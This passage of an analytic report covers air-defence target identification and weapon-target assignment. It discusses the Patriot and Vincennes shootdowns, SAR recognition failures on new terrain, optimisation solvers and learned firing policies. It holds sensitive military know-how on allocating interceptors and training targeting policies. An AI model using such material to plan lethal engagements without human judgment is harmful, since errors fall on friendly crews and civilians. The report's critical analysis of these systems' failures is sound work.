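The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, their IFF challenge got no answer, and they fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. It thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Criteria broad enough to include missiles Iraq wasn't known to have could add false alarms without catching more real attacks.

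The battery also had few ways to correct the mistake. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. It had not loaded the codes for IFF Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although the most likely fault in the Tornado, a loss of power to its IFF, may have disabled Mode 1 too. The crew received no cockpit warning of the fault.

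US Central Command's investigators reached a narrower conclusion. They blamed the misidentification on the transponder failure and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news story. The longer British list is more convincing, because transponders fail from time to time and a classifier that mistakes an aircraft for an incoming missile when that happens is itself faulty.

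The other jet was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery mistook for an Iraqi ballistic missile on 2 April. According to a press account of Central Command's findings, kept in the AI Incident Database, the battery notified the coordination centre above it, which then designated the jet's path as a missile track. This order of events suggests that the centre relied on the battery's report. If so, it repeated the battery's mistake with more authority.

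Both accidents happened in conditions where even a tiny error rate was dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which would be an excellent result in almost any test. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of how well the system suited its operators, counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the whole campaign, so the two errors come to 18 per cent of engagements.

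The Army had some warning. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify tracks, but Hawley found that software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem and operator training never covered it. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in the war, and the Defense Science Board wrote that many exercises had already shown this. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

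### USS Vincennes, 1988

In the Patriot cases the software had the wrong label, but on the US cruiser Vincennes the combat system's data were correct and the people reading them misinterpreted them. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

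The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to compare what the system recorded with what the crew reported. The airliner sent a civilian IFF code for its entire flight, but the ship's identification supervisor briefly saw a military reply with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airlines and the Iranian military. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield. The equipment accepted replies only from a set area, which an operator had to move by hand, so the area stayed where it was as the airliner flew towards the ship.

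The tapes show that the Airbus climbed throughout and was at nearly 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship, but in the last half minute or so before the captain decided to fire, an operator was reporting that it was descending. The investigators never fully explained this, but suggested that the operator might have misread the display, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical advisers thought that after the F-14 report the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the expected attack, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". Three other members of the watch supported the claim of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached it independently, so all four reports may have come from a single error.

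The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One officer said aloud that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. Another US warship nearby, the Sides, was watching the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because no one had detected military radar signals from it. The captain of the Vincennes also knew that no signals had been detected, but reasoned that an F-14 can fly with its radar off.

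The investigators and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. The investigators wrote that if the captain had relied only on the ship's own data system, he might not have fired. Crowe, in his review, thought the mistakes were not decisive. An attacker might send a civilian code, or fly along an airway to confuse its target, and could still attack from the airliner's altitude. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way.

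Crowe was right that none of these signs ruled out an attack. But if the crew may explain away every sign in an aircraft's favour, nothing the aircraft does can clear it. A likelihood ratio is more useful because it compares how often attackers and airliners behave this way. The investigators estimated that more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf, and most of them would have climbed steadily inside an airway after take-off, transmitting a civilian code. That evidence could have greatly lowered the odds of an attack without bringing them to zero. Whether the remaining risk was low enough to hold fire, with a ship's crew at stake, depended on *F* and *M*, and the captain had very little time to weigh them.

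The first public account also repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had told reporters that the aircraft was diving and outside the commercial air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

### Unfamiliar scenes

The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria and judge them too broad. Nobody can inspect a learned classifier's criteria that way, so researchers alter the images they feed it and measure how its accuracy changes.

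For more than 25 years, the standard test for recognising vehicles in radar pictures has been MSTAR, a US collection covering ten types of military vehicle. Current programs score about 99 per cent on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and trained a modern neural network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so the ground evidently contained features that correlated with the type of vehicle.

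Liu and colleagues built their newer collection to be more realistic, with 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained the network on the two simplest kinds, sandstone and bare soil, and then tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes, which were not in its training data. Random guessing among 40 types would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

| What the network could see | Accuracy on familiar scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
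|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

On new terrain, the network classified vehicles more accurately with the background removed, because the background that had helped it in training now caused errors. Even without the background, it classified fewer than a third of the vehicles correctly, so relying on the background is only part of the problem. A vehicle's own echo also changes, because buildings can cast a radar shadow over the vehicle and echoes from nearby trees can overlap with its own.

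The result holds for more than one network. Liu and colleagues tested ten methods on the same change of scene, and the best scored 33.6 per cent. The two that had scored about 96 per cent in familiar conditions fell to 16.5 and 19.5 per cent. One of those two had already been trained on about 180,000 radar images, but in Shaya's tests it relied on the background even more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs.

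The viewing angle matters too. When the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest one in the training data, accuracy averaged 57 per cent. At 30 degrees it was 39 per cent, and at 45 degrees 26 per cent. Real reference libraries have such gaps for some vehicles but not others, and that was worse than a gap for all of them. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing vehicles fell from 22 to 9 per cent, and the network labelled about nine in ten of their pictures as vehicles it had been trained on at that angle. An analyst would have seen good results on most vehicles and no warning that the results for the rest were unreliable. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard, in which the software compares the aircraft's viewing angle with the nearest example of each candidate and passes the picture to an analyst when the gap is large.

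These experiments used still radar images of civilian vehicles. Telling 40 types apart is harder than telling a missile from an airliner, and confusing two models of van may do no harm, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often a fielded air defence system errs. They do show that a test score may be a poor guide to performance in other conditions, and the base-rate calculation depends on that performance. If the ship's classifier caught 70 per cent of hostile tracks in new conditions and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, it would give 14 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only one flagged contact in eight would be an enemy.

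An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists electronic jamming and inputs altered to fool a classifier among the disturbances a recognition system should withstand. Deception also weakens the case for treating sensors as independent, because an enemy may try to mislead two sensors at once, even if they would rarely fail together by chance.

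### What an object's type leaves open

A classifier may correctly identify a military truck or a person carrying a rifle and still leave their role unclear. The person may be an enemy fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding animals, and the truck may carry ammunition or wounded soldiers. Where many civilians own rifles, carrying one is weak evidence that a person is a fighter, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. A sharper camera won't change that, because the picture already shows the rifle clearly but doesn't establish who the person is or what they are doing.

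Someone who was certainly a fighter a minute ago may now be wounded and unable to fight, or trying to surrender, and the law of armed conflict protects people in either condition. From above, a wounded person lying still can look much like a fighter taking cover. Raised hands may be visible, but a crew that wants to surrender might only stop its vehicle and climb out. Training a classifier to recognize these conditions requires reliably labeled examples, and often only the person in the image knows the right label. If analysts label the examples by looking at the same images, the program learns to reproduce their guesses, including the wrong ones.

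It is no easier to tell what an aircraft's crew intends. After the Vincennes disaster, the investigators recommended telling Iran that no country's navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". They proposed that US ships should presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf harmless only if it stayed above 25,000 feet, which radar can measure. Surrender cannot be measured in this way. A system can record that a person has dropped a weapon or stopped moving, but someone still has to decide what that means, and the law has its own rule for cases of doubt. A label that was correct when the software produced it may also be out of date by the time anyone fires.

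## Assigning weapons to targets as an optimisation problem

Once a crew has decided which contacts are hostile, it must choose what to fire at each of them. Weapon-target assignment is the problem of dividing a limited stock of weapons among targets to minimise the expected threat that survives. The choice is simple with one aircraft and one suitable missile, but a crew facing twenty drones with a mixed stock of interceptors could never compare all the possible plans by hand. Researchers have treated the choice as a mathematical problem since the 1950s.

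In the static version, the defender knows every target and every weapon at the start and fires once, without seeing any results in between. The task is to

minimise Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ),

where Σⱼ means "add up over all targets" and Πᵢ means "multiply over all weapons".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i* | The number of a weapon, from 1 to *M* |
| *j* | The number of a target, from 1 to *N* |
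| *V*ⱼ | The value of target *j*: how much harm it threatens if it survives |
| *p*ᵢⱼ | The probability that weapon *i* destroys target *j* |
| *x*ᵢⱼ | 1 if the plan sends weapon *i* to target *j*, and 0 if it does not |

The bracket is the probability of a miss if the plan sends weapon *i* to target *j*, and otherwise it equals 1 and has no effect. The product of the brackets is the chance that target *j* survives everything fired at it, and multiplying by *V*ⱼ gives the expected threat. Each weapon can go to only one target, so its *x* values may add up to no more than 1.

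### Three interceptors and two drones

Suppose two drones are approaching the invented warship, which has three identical interceptors left. Drone A has a value of 10 and drone B a value of 6, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying the drone it is fired at. A drone has a 0.3 chance of surviving one interceptor, a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving two, and a 0.027 chance of surviving three.

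| Fired at A | Fired at B | Threat left from A | Threat left from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.54 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.16 | 10.16 |

The best plan is to send two interceptors to A and one to B. Sending all three to A, the more dangerous drone, is worse because the third interceptor would reduce the expected threat by only 0.63 there, compared with 4.2 at B.

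A greedy rule reaches the same plan without listing the alternatives. It assigns interceptors one at a time, each where it would remove the most threat. The first would remove 7 at A or 4.2 at B, so it goes to A. The second would remove only 2.1 at A but still 4.2 at B, so it goes to B. The last would remove 2.1 at A or 1.26 at B, so it goes to A.

*Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) proves that the greedy rule always finds a best plan when the weapons are identical and each further weapon at a target adds less than the one before. Successive interceptors add 7, 2.1 and 0.63 at target A, and 4.2, 1.26 and 0.38 at target B. No plan with three interceptors can gain more than the sum of the three largest numbers in the two lists, 7, 4.2 and 2.1. The greedy rule picks exactly these because the numbers in each list decrease.

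If the targets are identical too, the rule amounts to spreading the shots evenly. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) shows that whenever one threat has at least two more interceptors than another, moving one interceptor across lowers the expected number of threats that get through. With 21 interceptors, ten threats and a success probability of 0.8 per interceptor, even spreading lets through 0.37 threats on average, while assigning each interceptor at random lets through 1.74. When ships or batteries fire without coordinating, their combined fire may be closer to random assignment.

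### Why mixed weapons make the problem hard

The greedy rule can fail once the weapons differ. Replace the three interceptors with one long-range missile and one gun, again with invented numbers:

| | Against A (value 10) | Against B (value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gun | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The largest single gain is 9, from firing the missile at A, so the greedy rule makes that assignment first. The gun is nearly useless against B, so the rule assigns it to A as well, for a further gain of 0.8. The total threat left is 6.2. Sending the gun to A and the missile to B would leave only 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. The greedy rule does worse because it uses the missile on A, where the gun is almost as effective, and leaves nothing effective to use against B.

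To be sure of avoiding such mistakes, a program has to consider combinations, and their number grows very quickly. Twenty different weapons and twenty targets allow 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, plans that use every weapon. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all. *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) notes that Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved the problem NP-complete in 1986. Nobody has found a method for NP-complete problems that is fast in every case.

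But that result concerns the worst cases, and the cases a defender meets may be easier. The formula has two awkward features that a good method can work around. Weapons come in whole numbers, so a program can't improve a plan through arbitrarily small changes, and the benefit of a weapon depends on which other weapons go to the same target.

### How exact solvers restructure the problem

One approach uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a target's chance of survival is the sum of one fixed number for each weapon fired at it. Converting that sum back into a probability requires an exponential curve. The method approximates this curve with a chain of short straight lines, so that standard software for linear problems with whole-number variables can solve the assignment problem. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure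 Protection* (Norkin, 2026) uses one chain just below the curve and another just above it, so that the true answer lies between the two results.

The other approach picks one complete pattern of weapons for each target, such as "two interceptors at A", instead of assigning weapons one by one. The program can calculate in advance how much threat each pattern leaves, so the main problem no longer includes the multiplication. The program then has to pick one pattern per target without using any weapon twice. This is difficult because 400 different weapons allow about 10¹²⁰ patterns for each target.

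Column generation avoids listing every possible pattern. The solver starts with a few patterns and finds the best mixture of them, temporarily allowing fractions. It uses the result to calculate a value for each type of weapon, which is how much the total threat would fall if the defender had one more. Then it searches, target by target, for a new pattern whose remaining threat plus the value of its weapons is lower than for any pattern it already has for that target.

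In the three-interceptor example, a penalty of 2 per interceptor gives the right answer. For drone A, the remaining threat plus the penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 with one interceptor, 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 with two, and 0.27 + 6 = 6.27 with three, so two is best. For drone B, one interceptor gives the lowest total, 1.8 + 2 = 3.8. These assignments use exactly the three interceptors in stock. At a penalty of 1, the assignments with the lowest totals would use four interceptors, one more than the ship has, so the penalty has to rise.

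When no new pattern helps, the solver has a lower limit on the threat that any plan must leave. If its current answer still contains fractions, such as half of one pattern and half of another, it splits the problem into cases and discards every case whose lower limit is higher than the threat left by a complete plan it has already found. This method, called branch and bound, can prove that a plan is the best while examining only a tiny share of the possibilities.

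### Sizes and times

In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could solve a problem with even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their best exact method solved one with 80 of each in about 16 hours. They also built an approximate method that took about a second to come within 0.001 per cent of the best answer for 200 weapons and 200 targets, which would already have been good enough for many purposes. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) combines patterns, prices and branching in an exact method that handles 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop.

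Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, rebuilt that method and compared it with two others on three public collections of test problems. They also ran it alone on a set of very large artificial problems. They used an ordinary desktop computer with an eight-core processor and 32 GB of memory. The times below are for the Bertsimas and Paskov method.

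| Weapons | Targets | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.105 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.539 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 4.5 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | 114 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | 1,169 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 184 |

The 400-by-400 case took about half a second, plus 0.13 seconds to find a starting set of patterns, which the article lists separately. The other two methods took 0.9 and 10.3 seconds on the same case. The 80-by-80 time is about three million times shorter than the 2003 time, though the computers differ and the test problems may too.

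Problem size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. Raising the number of weapons by half, from 5,000 to 7,500, made the calculation take more than fifty times as long, probably because the solver then had many more ways to assign several weapons to one target. Pytlak and colleagues also use a rounding shortcut. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the best plan, although the result is typically very close.

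No ship faces 10,000 missiles, and at realistic problem sizes the calculation now takes almost no time compared with the rest of the strike chain. The crew in the invented example spent 120 seconds identifying one aircraft, and a faster solver can't shorten that or improve the inputs. Ahuja and colleagues tested their methods on random target values and hit probabilities because the real ones are classified. Results like theirs therefore measure how fast a program solves the formula and give little evidence of how well its plans would work in battle.

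### Missiles stopped or assets saved

The standard formula adds up the value of the missiles that get through, but a defender usually cares about what those missiles hit. The two aims can lead to opposite plans. Hosein and Athans distinguish target-based models, which assign values to the incoming missiles, from asset-based models, which assign values to the ships, bases or cities under attack.

*The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a companion paper by Hosein and Athans, illustrates the difference with an example. An enemy fires 100 missiles at ten equally valuable assets, ten at each, and any missile that gets through destroys its asset. The defender has 200 interceptors, each with a 0.6 chance of success.

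With two interceptors for every missile, 16 missiles get through on average. An asset survives only if all ten missiles aimed at it fail. The probability of that is 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17, so on average fewer than two of the ten assets survive. The best plan for a single salvo gives up five assets and puts four interceptors on every missile aimed at the other five. About 51 missiles then get through, but an average of 3.9 assets survive.

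A defender following the target-based formula would choose the first plan and save fewer than half as many assets. But the asset-based version requires knowing where each missile is going, and Hosein and Athans write that without that information the target-based approach is the best available. The asset-based version also produces a plan that deliberately leaves some people undefended. A commander may be willing to order that, but should at least know that the software's objective implies it.

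The answer also depends on the objective. If one hit would sink the ship, the crew may want the highest chance of stopping both drones. The values of 10 and 6 then no longer matter, and the chance is 0.91 × 0.7 ≈ 0.64 whether the crew fires two interceptors at A and one at B, or one at A and two at B.

### Firing, observing and planning again

A defender with time for a second shot can do better by looking at the result of the first. Suppose that the ship fires one interceptor at each drone and keeps the third. There is a 49 per cent chance that both drones are gone and the ship still has an interceptor. If one survives, the third goes to that one, and if both survive it goes to A. The expected threat left is

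0.09 × 9 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.21 × 1.8 ≈ 1.8,

compared with 2.7 for the best single salvo. The gain comes from not firing at drones that no longer exist. Norkin makes the same point about a single target: firing up to three interceptors one after another has the same chance of a hit as firing all three together, but uses fewer on average. With a success probability of 0.7 the average is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 interceptors.

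In the case with ten assets, Hosein and Athans found a plan that fires 100 of the 200 interceptors first, one at each missile, then observes the outcome and fires the rest at the missiles that survive. It saves at least 7.1 assets on average, compared with 3.9 without that observation.

Finding the best dynamic plan is much harder than solving the static problem, because the plan must specify what to do after every possible result. A hundred targets, each either surviving or destroyed, have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than 10³⁰. Pytlak and colleagues therefore use a receding horizon. Their program plans all remaining rounds as if nothing unexpected will happen, carries out only the first, observes which targets and weapons are left, and plans again.

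They tried this over three rounds, with 200 simulated runs of each case, and compared it with a single salvo. Each test had four versions, one in which the hit probabilities stayed constant from round to round, one in which they varied at random, one in which they rose and one in which they fell.

| Weapons | Targets | Average threat left, one salvo | Average threat left, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
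| 200 | 100 | 63 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | 1,269 to 1,332 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,884 | 4,694 to 4,762 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | 3,478 to 3,531 |

With equal numbers of weapons and targets, replanning halved the remaining threat. About 40 targets survived either way, but with replanning they were less dangerous ones. With four targets for every weapon, replanning made no clear difference. This is expected, because a defender that short of weapons seldom fires two at the same target and so has few to save.

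These tests support a narrower claim than the article's opening suggests. The stated reason for needing a dynamic method is that new targets appear at random, but none appeared in any of the runs. The simulation also revealed exactly which targets had survived each round, whereas a real crew may mistake a damaged drone for a destroyed one. Pytlak and colleagues say that finding a good method for the random version remains an open problem.

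Replanning still helps when new targets arrive, provided the ship has interceptors left. Suppose it has destroyed A but not B, and a drone C with a value of 8 appears. The old plan would fire the last interceptor at B and remove 4.2 of expected threat. A new plan would fire it at C and remove 5.6. If the ship had already fired all three interceptors, replanning could not help. The program therefore needs to count some benefit from holding weapons back. The standard formula includes no such benefit, and firing always lowers its total a little. In the tests above, the program used up its whole stock by the third round even when no targets were left.

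Simple rules may be enough for much of this. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who can fire a fixed number of shots each round and then sees the results. Spreading the shots evenly over the surviving threats is the best rule when all threats are equally hard to destroy. When they differ, even spreading takes only a limited number of extra rounds on average to clear the attack, however many threats there are, provided that the number of shots per round grows in proportion to the number of threats. Greedy rules that use the differences did better in the paper's experiments and came close to the best result, but they require knowing how hard each threat is to destroy. A crew that doesn't know this may be better off with the even spread. Programs can also learn a firing rule by trial and error, which the next section covers.

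### What the standard formula leaves out

The simplest omission is the cost of the weapon. Norkin describes versions of the problem that add the cost of all the weapons fired to the threat that survives. If an interceptor is worth 3 to the ship, because of its price or because it may be needed for a later attack, the ship should not fire the third shot in the example, which reduces the surviving threat by only 2.1.

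A low average can also hide a serious risk from one target. Norkin's models let the planner require a minimum chance of destroying that target, but meeting the requirement can raise the total expected threat. Two interceptors give a 91 per cent chance of destroying A. If a commander insists on 95 per cent, A needs all three, B gets none, and the total rises from 2.7 to 6.27.

The most serious omission is that the formula treats every target as certainly hostile. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that drone B is in fact a friendly aircraft, a figure that might come from the kind of evidence described in the previous section. Let *L* be the harm from losing that aircraft, on the same scale as the drones' values. One interceptor fired at B then changes the expected harm in two ways. It removes 0.7 × 0.9 × 6 of threat and adds 0.7 × 0.1 × *L* of loss. Firing does net harm when

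0.1 × *L* > 0.9 × 6, that is, when *L* > 54.

The 0.7 cancels because a more accurate interceptor is also more dangerous to a friend by the same factor. At nine-to-one odds that the contact is hostile, firing makes sense only if losing a friend is less than nine times as bad as letting this drone through. This is the threshold rule for classifiers, with firing in place of flagging. Keevers's *Naval Gunfire Support Under Uncertainty* uses a related rule for a ship shelling a target, in which the ship stops when the expected downside of continuing the engagement exceeds the expected gain from the next shot.

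The correction is easy to write down. If *h*ⱼ is the probability that target *j* is hostile, replace its value *V*ⱼ in the formula with

*h*ⱼ × *V*ⱼ − (1 − *h*ⱼ) × *L*ⱼ.

When this is negative, the best plan sends nothing to that target. If *L* is 100, the plan that looked best, with two interceptors at A and one at B, has an expected harm of 0.9 + 1.62 + 7 = 9.52. Sending all three to A lowers the expected harm to 0.27 + 5.4 = 5.67. The standard formula gives 2.7 for the first plan and 6.27 for the second, so a solver that uses it will choose the worse plan.

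The corrected formula still compares only firing and not firing. Often the crew could also find out more first, for example by radio, but a program that only assigns weapons will never propose this. If the crew could identify B with certainty before using the last interceptor, without losing time or accuracy, the expected harm would be 0.9 + 1.62 = 2.52, less than half that of the best plan without the check. Checking first reduces expected harm even when firing at once would be justified. With *L* at 20, well below 54, firing at B immediately gives a total of 3.92, while checking first still gives 2.52. A real check takes time and may be wrong, so the benefit would be smaller.

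### Who sets the values

All of these numbers come from outside the optimisation. In Hosein and Athans' models, the defender assigns values to its own assets, and a missile's value may depend on its type and probable point of impact. In the process that Pytlak and colleagues outline, a program that runs earlier assesses the threat, partly by inferring an aircraft's intent from its movements.

*A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) ranks contacts by a threat score, computed from factors such as the type of target, range, speed, altitude and intent, and tests the result on a simulated air attack. A cargo aircraft that intends to attack from very close range scores higher than a far more lethal fighter a long way off. This is sensible if the intent is known, but the investigators of the Vincennes disaster concluded that no navy could assess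 the intentions of an aircraft in flight. The score looks just as precise when the intent is a guess.

Whoever chooses the factors and weights has therefore made part of the decision to fire, perhaps years earlier and without any particular aircraft in mind. That person may be a commander setting priorities or an engineer filling in default settings. The officer at the console sees a recommended pairing of weapon and target, but would need to know the values behind it to tell whether the program ranked A higher because A was more dangerous or because someone had set a value to 10.

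The standard formula needs only relative values, so doubling both drones' values would not change the best plan. Once the formula includes *L* or the cost of an interceptor, everything has to be on one scale, and someone must state how many drones getting through would be as bad as shooting down a friendly crew. People may reasonably refuse to put a number on that, but leaving the term out is equivalent to setting it to zero. Harm to civilians raises the same difficulty. The legal test for it is proportionality, which a later section explains.

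### What wrong inputs do

Some errors matter little. In the example, sending two interceptors to A and one to B remains the best plan for any value of B between 0.9 and 10, so a rough estimate is enough. An error in the hit probability may also leave the best plan unchanged and make only the forecast wrong. If the true chance of hitting A is 0.5, the same plan is still best, but the expected remaining threat is 4.3 instead of the 2.7 the crew was counting on. In the asset-based model, Hosein and Athans found that the expected result was very sensitive to the hit probability when that probability was above 0.5.

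Multiplying the miss probabilities can give a misleading result if shots do not miss independently. Suppose the ship has A's position wrong in one case out of ten, so that every interceptor misses, and each interceptor otherwise has about a 0.78 chance of hitting. A single interceptor then succeeds 70 per cent of the time overall. Two interceptors leave A a 14 per cent chance of surviving, rather than the 9 per cent given by the formula, and further shots cannot reduce that chance below 10 per cent.

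Most of the literature treats the inputs as known, according to *The weapon target assignment problem under uncertainty*, although they come from training, tests, exercises, past events and personal experience. Park and El-Amine (2023), in *The Robust Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, compare three ways of planning when information about targets is uncertain. A planner can aim for the best average result, the best worst-case result, or the least regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen plan's result and the best result possible in hindsight. The regret model is less cautious than the worst-case model but takes much more computing.

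The choice between them can change which target the spare interceptor is fired at. Suppose B has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of carrying a large warhead, which would make it worth 20. Its average value is 8.8, below A's 10, so a planner who goes by averages fires two interceptors at A. If B does have the large warhead, that plan leaves an expected surviving value of 6.9, while firing two at B would have left 4.8. A planner who prepares for the worst case or tries to minimise regret therefore fires two at B, and no calculation can settle which attitude to risk is right.

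A wrong identity does more damage than any of these errors, because it changes whether firing helps or harms. The crew of the Gettysburg mistook two returning friendly jets for anti-ship missiles. An assignment program would give a high value to a contact labelled as a missile and heading for a carrier. The best plan sends more interceptors at higher-value targets, so mislabelling a friendly jet this way would increase the number assigned to it.

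## Assignment by reinforcement learning and by swarms

A defender who can fire, look at the result and fire again needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation that may arise. The replanning methods described above solve the assignment problem again after each round instead of writing this rule down. Reinforcement learning produces the rule by having a program play through many simulated attacks and adjust its choices by trial and error to earn a high total reward. Training is slow but happens before any real attack, and the trained program can then turn a situation into an assignment almost at once.

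### From a table of values to a trained policy

The invented ship has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, to use against two drones. This case is small enough to solve completely. Suppose the ship has time for two rounds of firing.

The state is everything that matters for later choices, which here is the drones still flying, the interceptors left and the rounds left. An action is how many interceptors to fire at each drone in this round. The reward is a score that falls by 10 points if A gets through and by 6 if B does. The value function gives the score the ship will get on average from each state onward if the later choices are good.

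With one round and one interceptor left, the values are easy to work out:

| Drones still flying | Best action | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hold fire | 0 |
| B only | Fire at B | −1.8 |
| A only | Fire at A | −3 |
| Both | Fire at A | −9 |

One round earlier, if the ship fires one interceptor at each drone and keeps the third, it reaches one of these four states. The average of their values, weighted by the chance of reaching each, is about −1.8, as in the previous section. Firing all three at once scores −2.7 at best, so the ship should hold one back. This method, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the last round and always finds a best policy.

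Calculating an exact best policy soon becomes impractical, because each extra drone doubles the number of combinations of surviving drones. The number of possible actions grows too, and a crew can divide 30 shots among ten drones in more than 200 million ways. Chen and colleagues calculated exact best policies for two to seven threats, but found that ten to thirty threats required too much computation and used simulation instead.

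A learning program uses trial and error instead of filling in the table. It starts with nearly random choices, plays a simulated attack and records the rewards. Then it makes the choices that led to better scores than expected a little more likely, and the others a little less. It bases its expectations on its own estimate of the value function, which it also corrects as it goes. Both the policy and the estimate are usually neural networks, so what the program learns in one state also changes what it does in similar states it has never encountered. This makes large problems manageable, but nobody can read the resulting policy line by line to see what it will do.

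### Learned policies against solvers and simple rules

Early attempts were slow. Pytlak and colleagues report that older methods, which used a neural network to approximate the value function, needed several hours for problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets. Training presumably took most of that time. The older work also addressed a harder problem, because the defender had to decide how many interceptors to save for later attacks.

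Exact solvers have since weakened the case for using trained networks to save time. In Pytlak and colleagues' own tests with 400 weapons and 400 targets, solving the problem from scratch took 2.3 to 2.9 seconds in the first of three rounds and less than a second in each of the others. A trained network would still be quicker. *Fast Assignment in Asset-Guarding Engagements using Function Approximation* (2024) describes training a network in advance to imitate an optimiser's answers for engagements with equal numbers of interceptors and targets. But such a network can't be expected to produce better assignments than the optimiser it copies.

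Simple rules are also hard to beat. With two to seven threats, Chen and colleagues' greedy rules came within about 1 per cent of the best possible result on average, so a learned policy could gain almost nothing over them. Spreading shots evenly came within 15 per cent. One greedy rule was best for clearing the attack quickly or stopping everything by a deadline, and another was best for wasting as few shots as possible. Learning doesn't remove the need to choose an aim, because someone has to write it into the reward before training starts.

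The case for reinforcement learning is better where the standard formula fits the problem badly. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, built a simulator with some of the complications that the formula omits. Fifty drones of differing speed, size and explosive power fly towards an area with three protected zones and four defending weapons. Each weapon needs time to swing towards a new target and to recharge after firing. The program receives imprecise positions and sometimes the wrong class of explosive, and at each step it picks a target for every weapon. Palmas trained the program for 80 million steps, then compared it with a hand-written rule in 500 simulated attacks.

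| Average result | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, as a share of the maximum | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| Time weapons spent locked on a target | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Use of available weapons | 55.0% | 63.3% |

Cutting damage by more than a fifth is a real improvement, but the hand-written rule used for comparison was weak. It scored each drone by its explosive power and its distance from the zones, giving more weight to large and valuable zones. It did not account for which way the drone was flying or which way each weapon was pointing. Part of the gain may therefore come from swinging the weapons around less, which a better hand-written rule could also do. Palmas otherwise compared the learned policy only with random choice, so it is unclear whether the policy would beat a solver that replans at every step.

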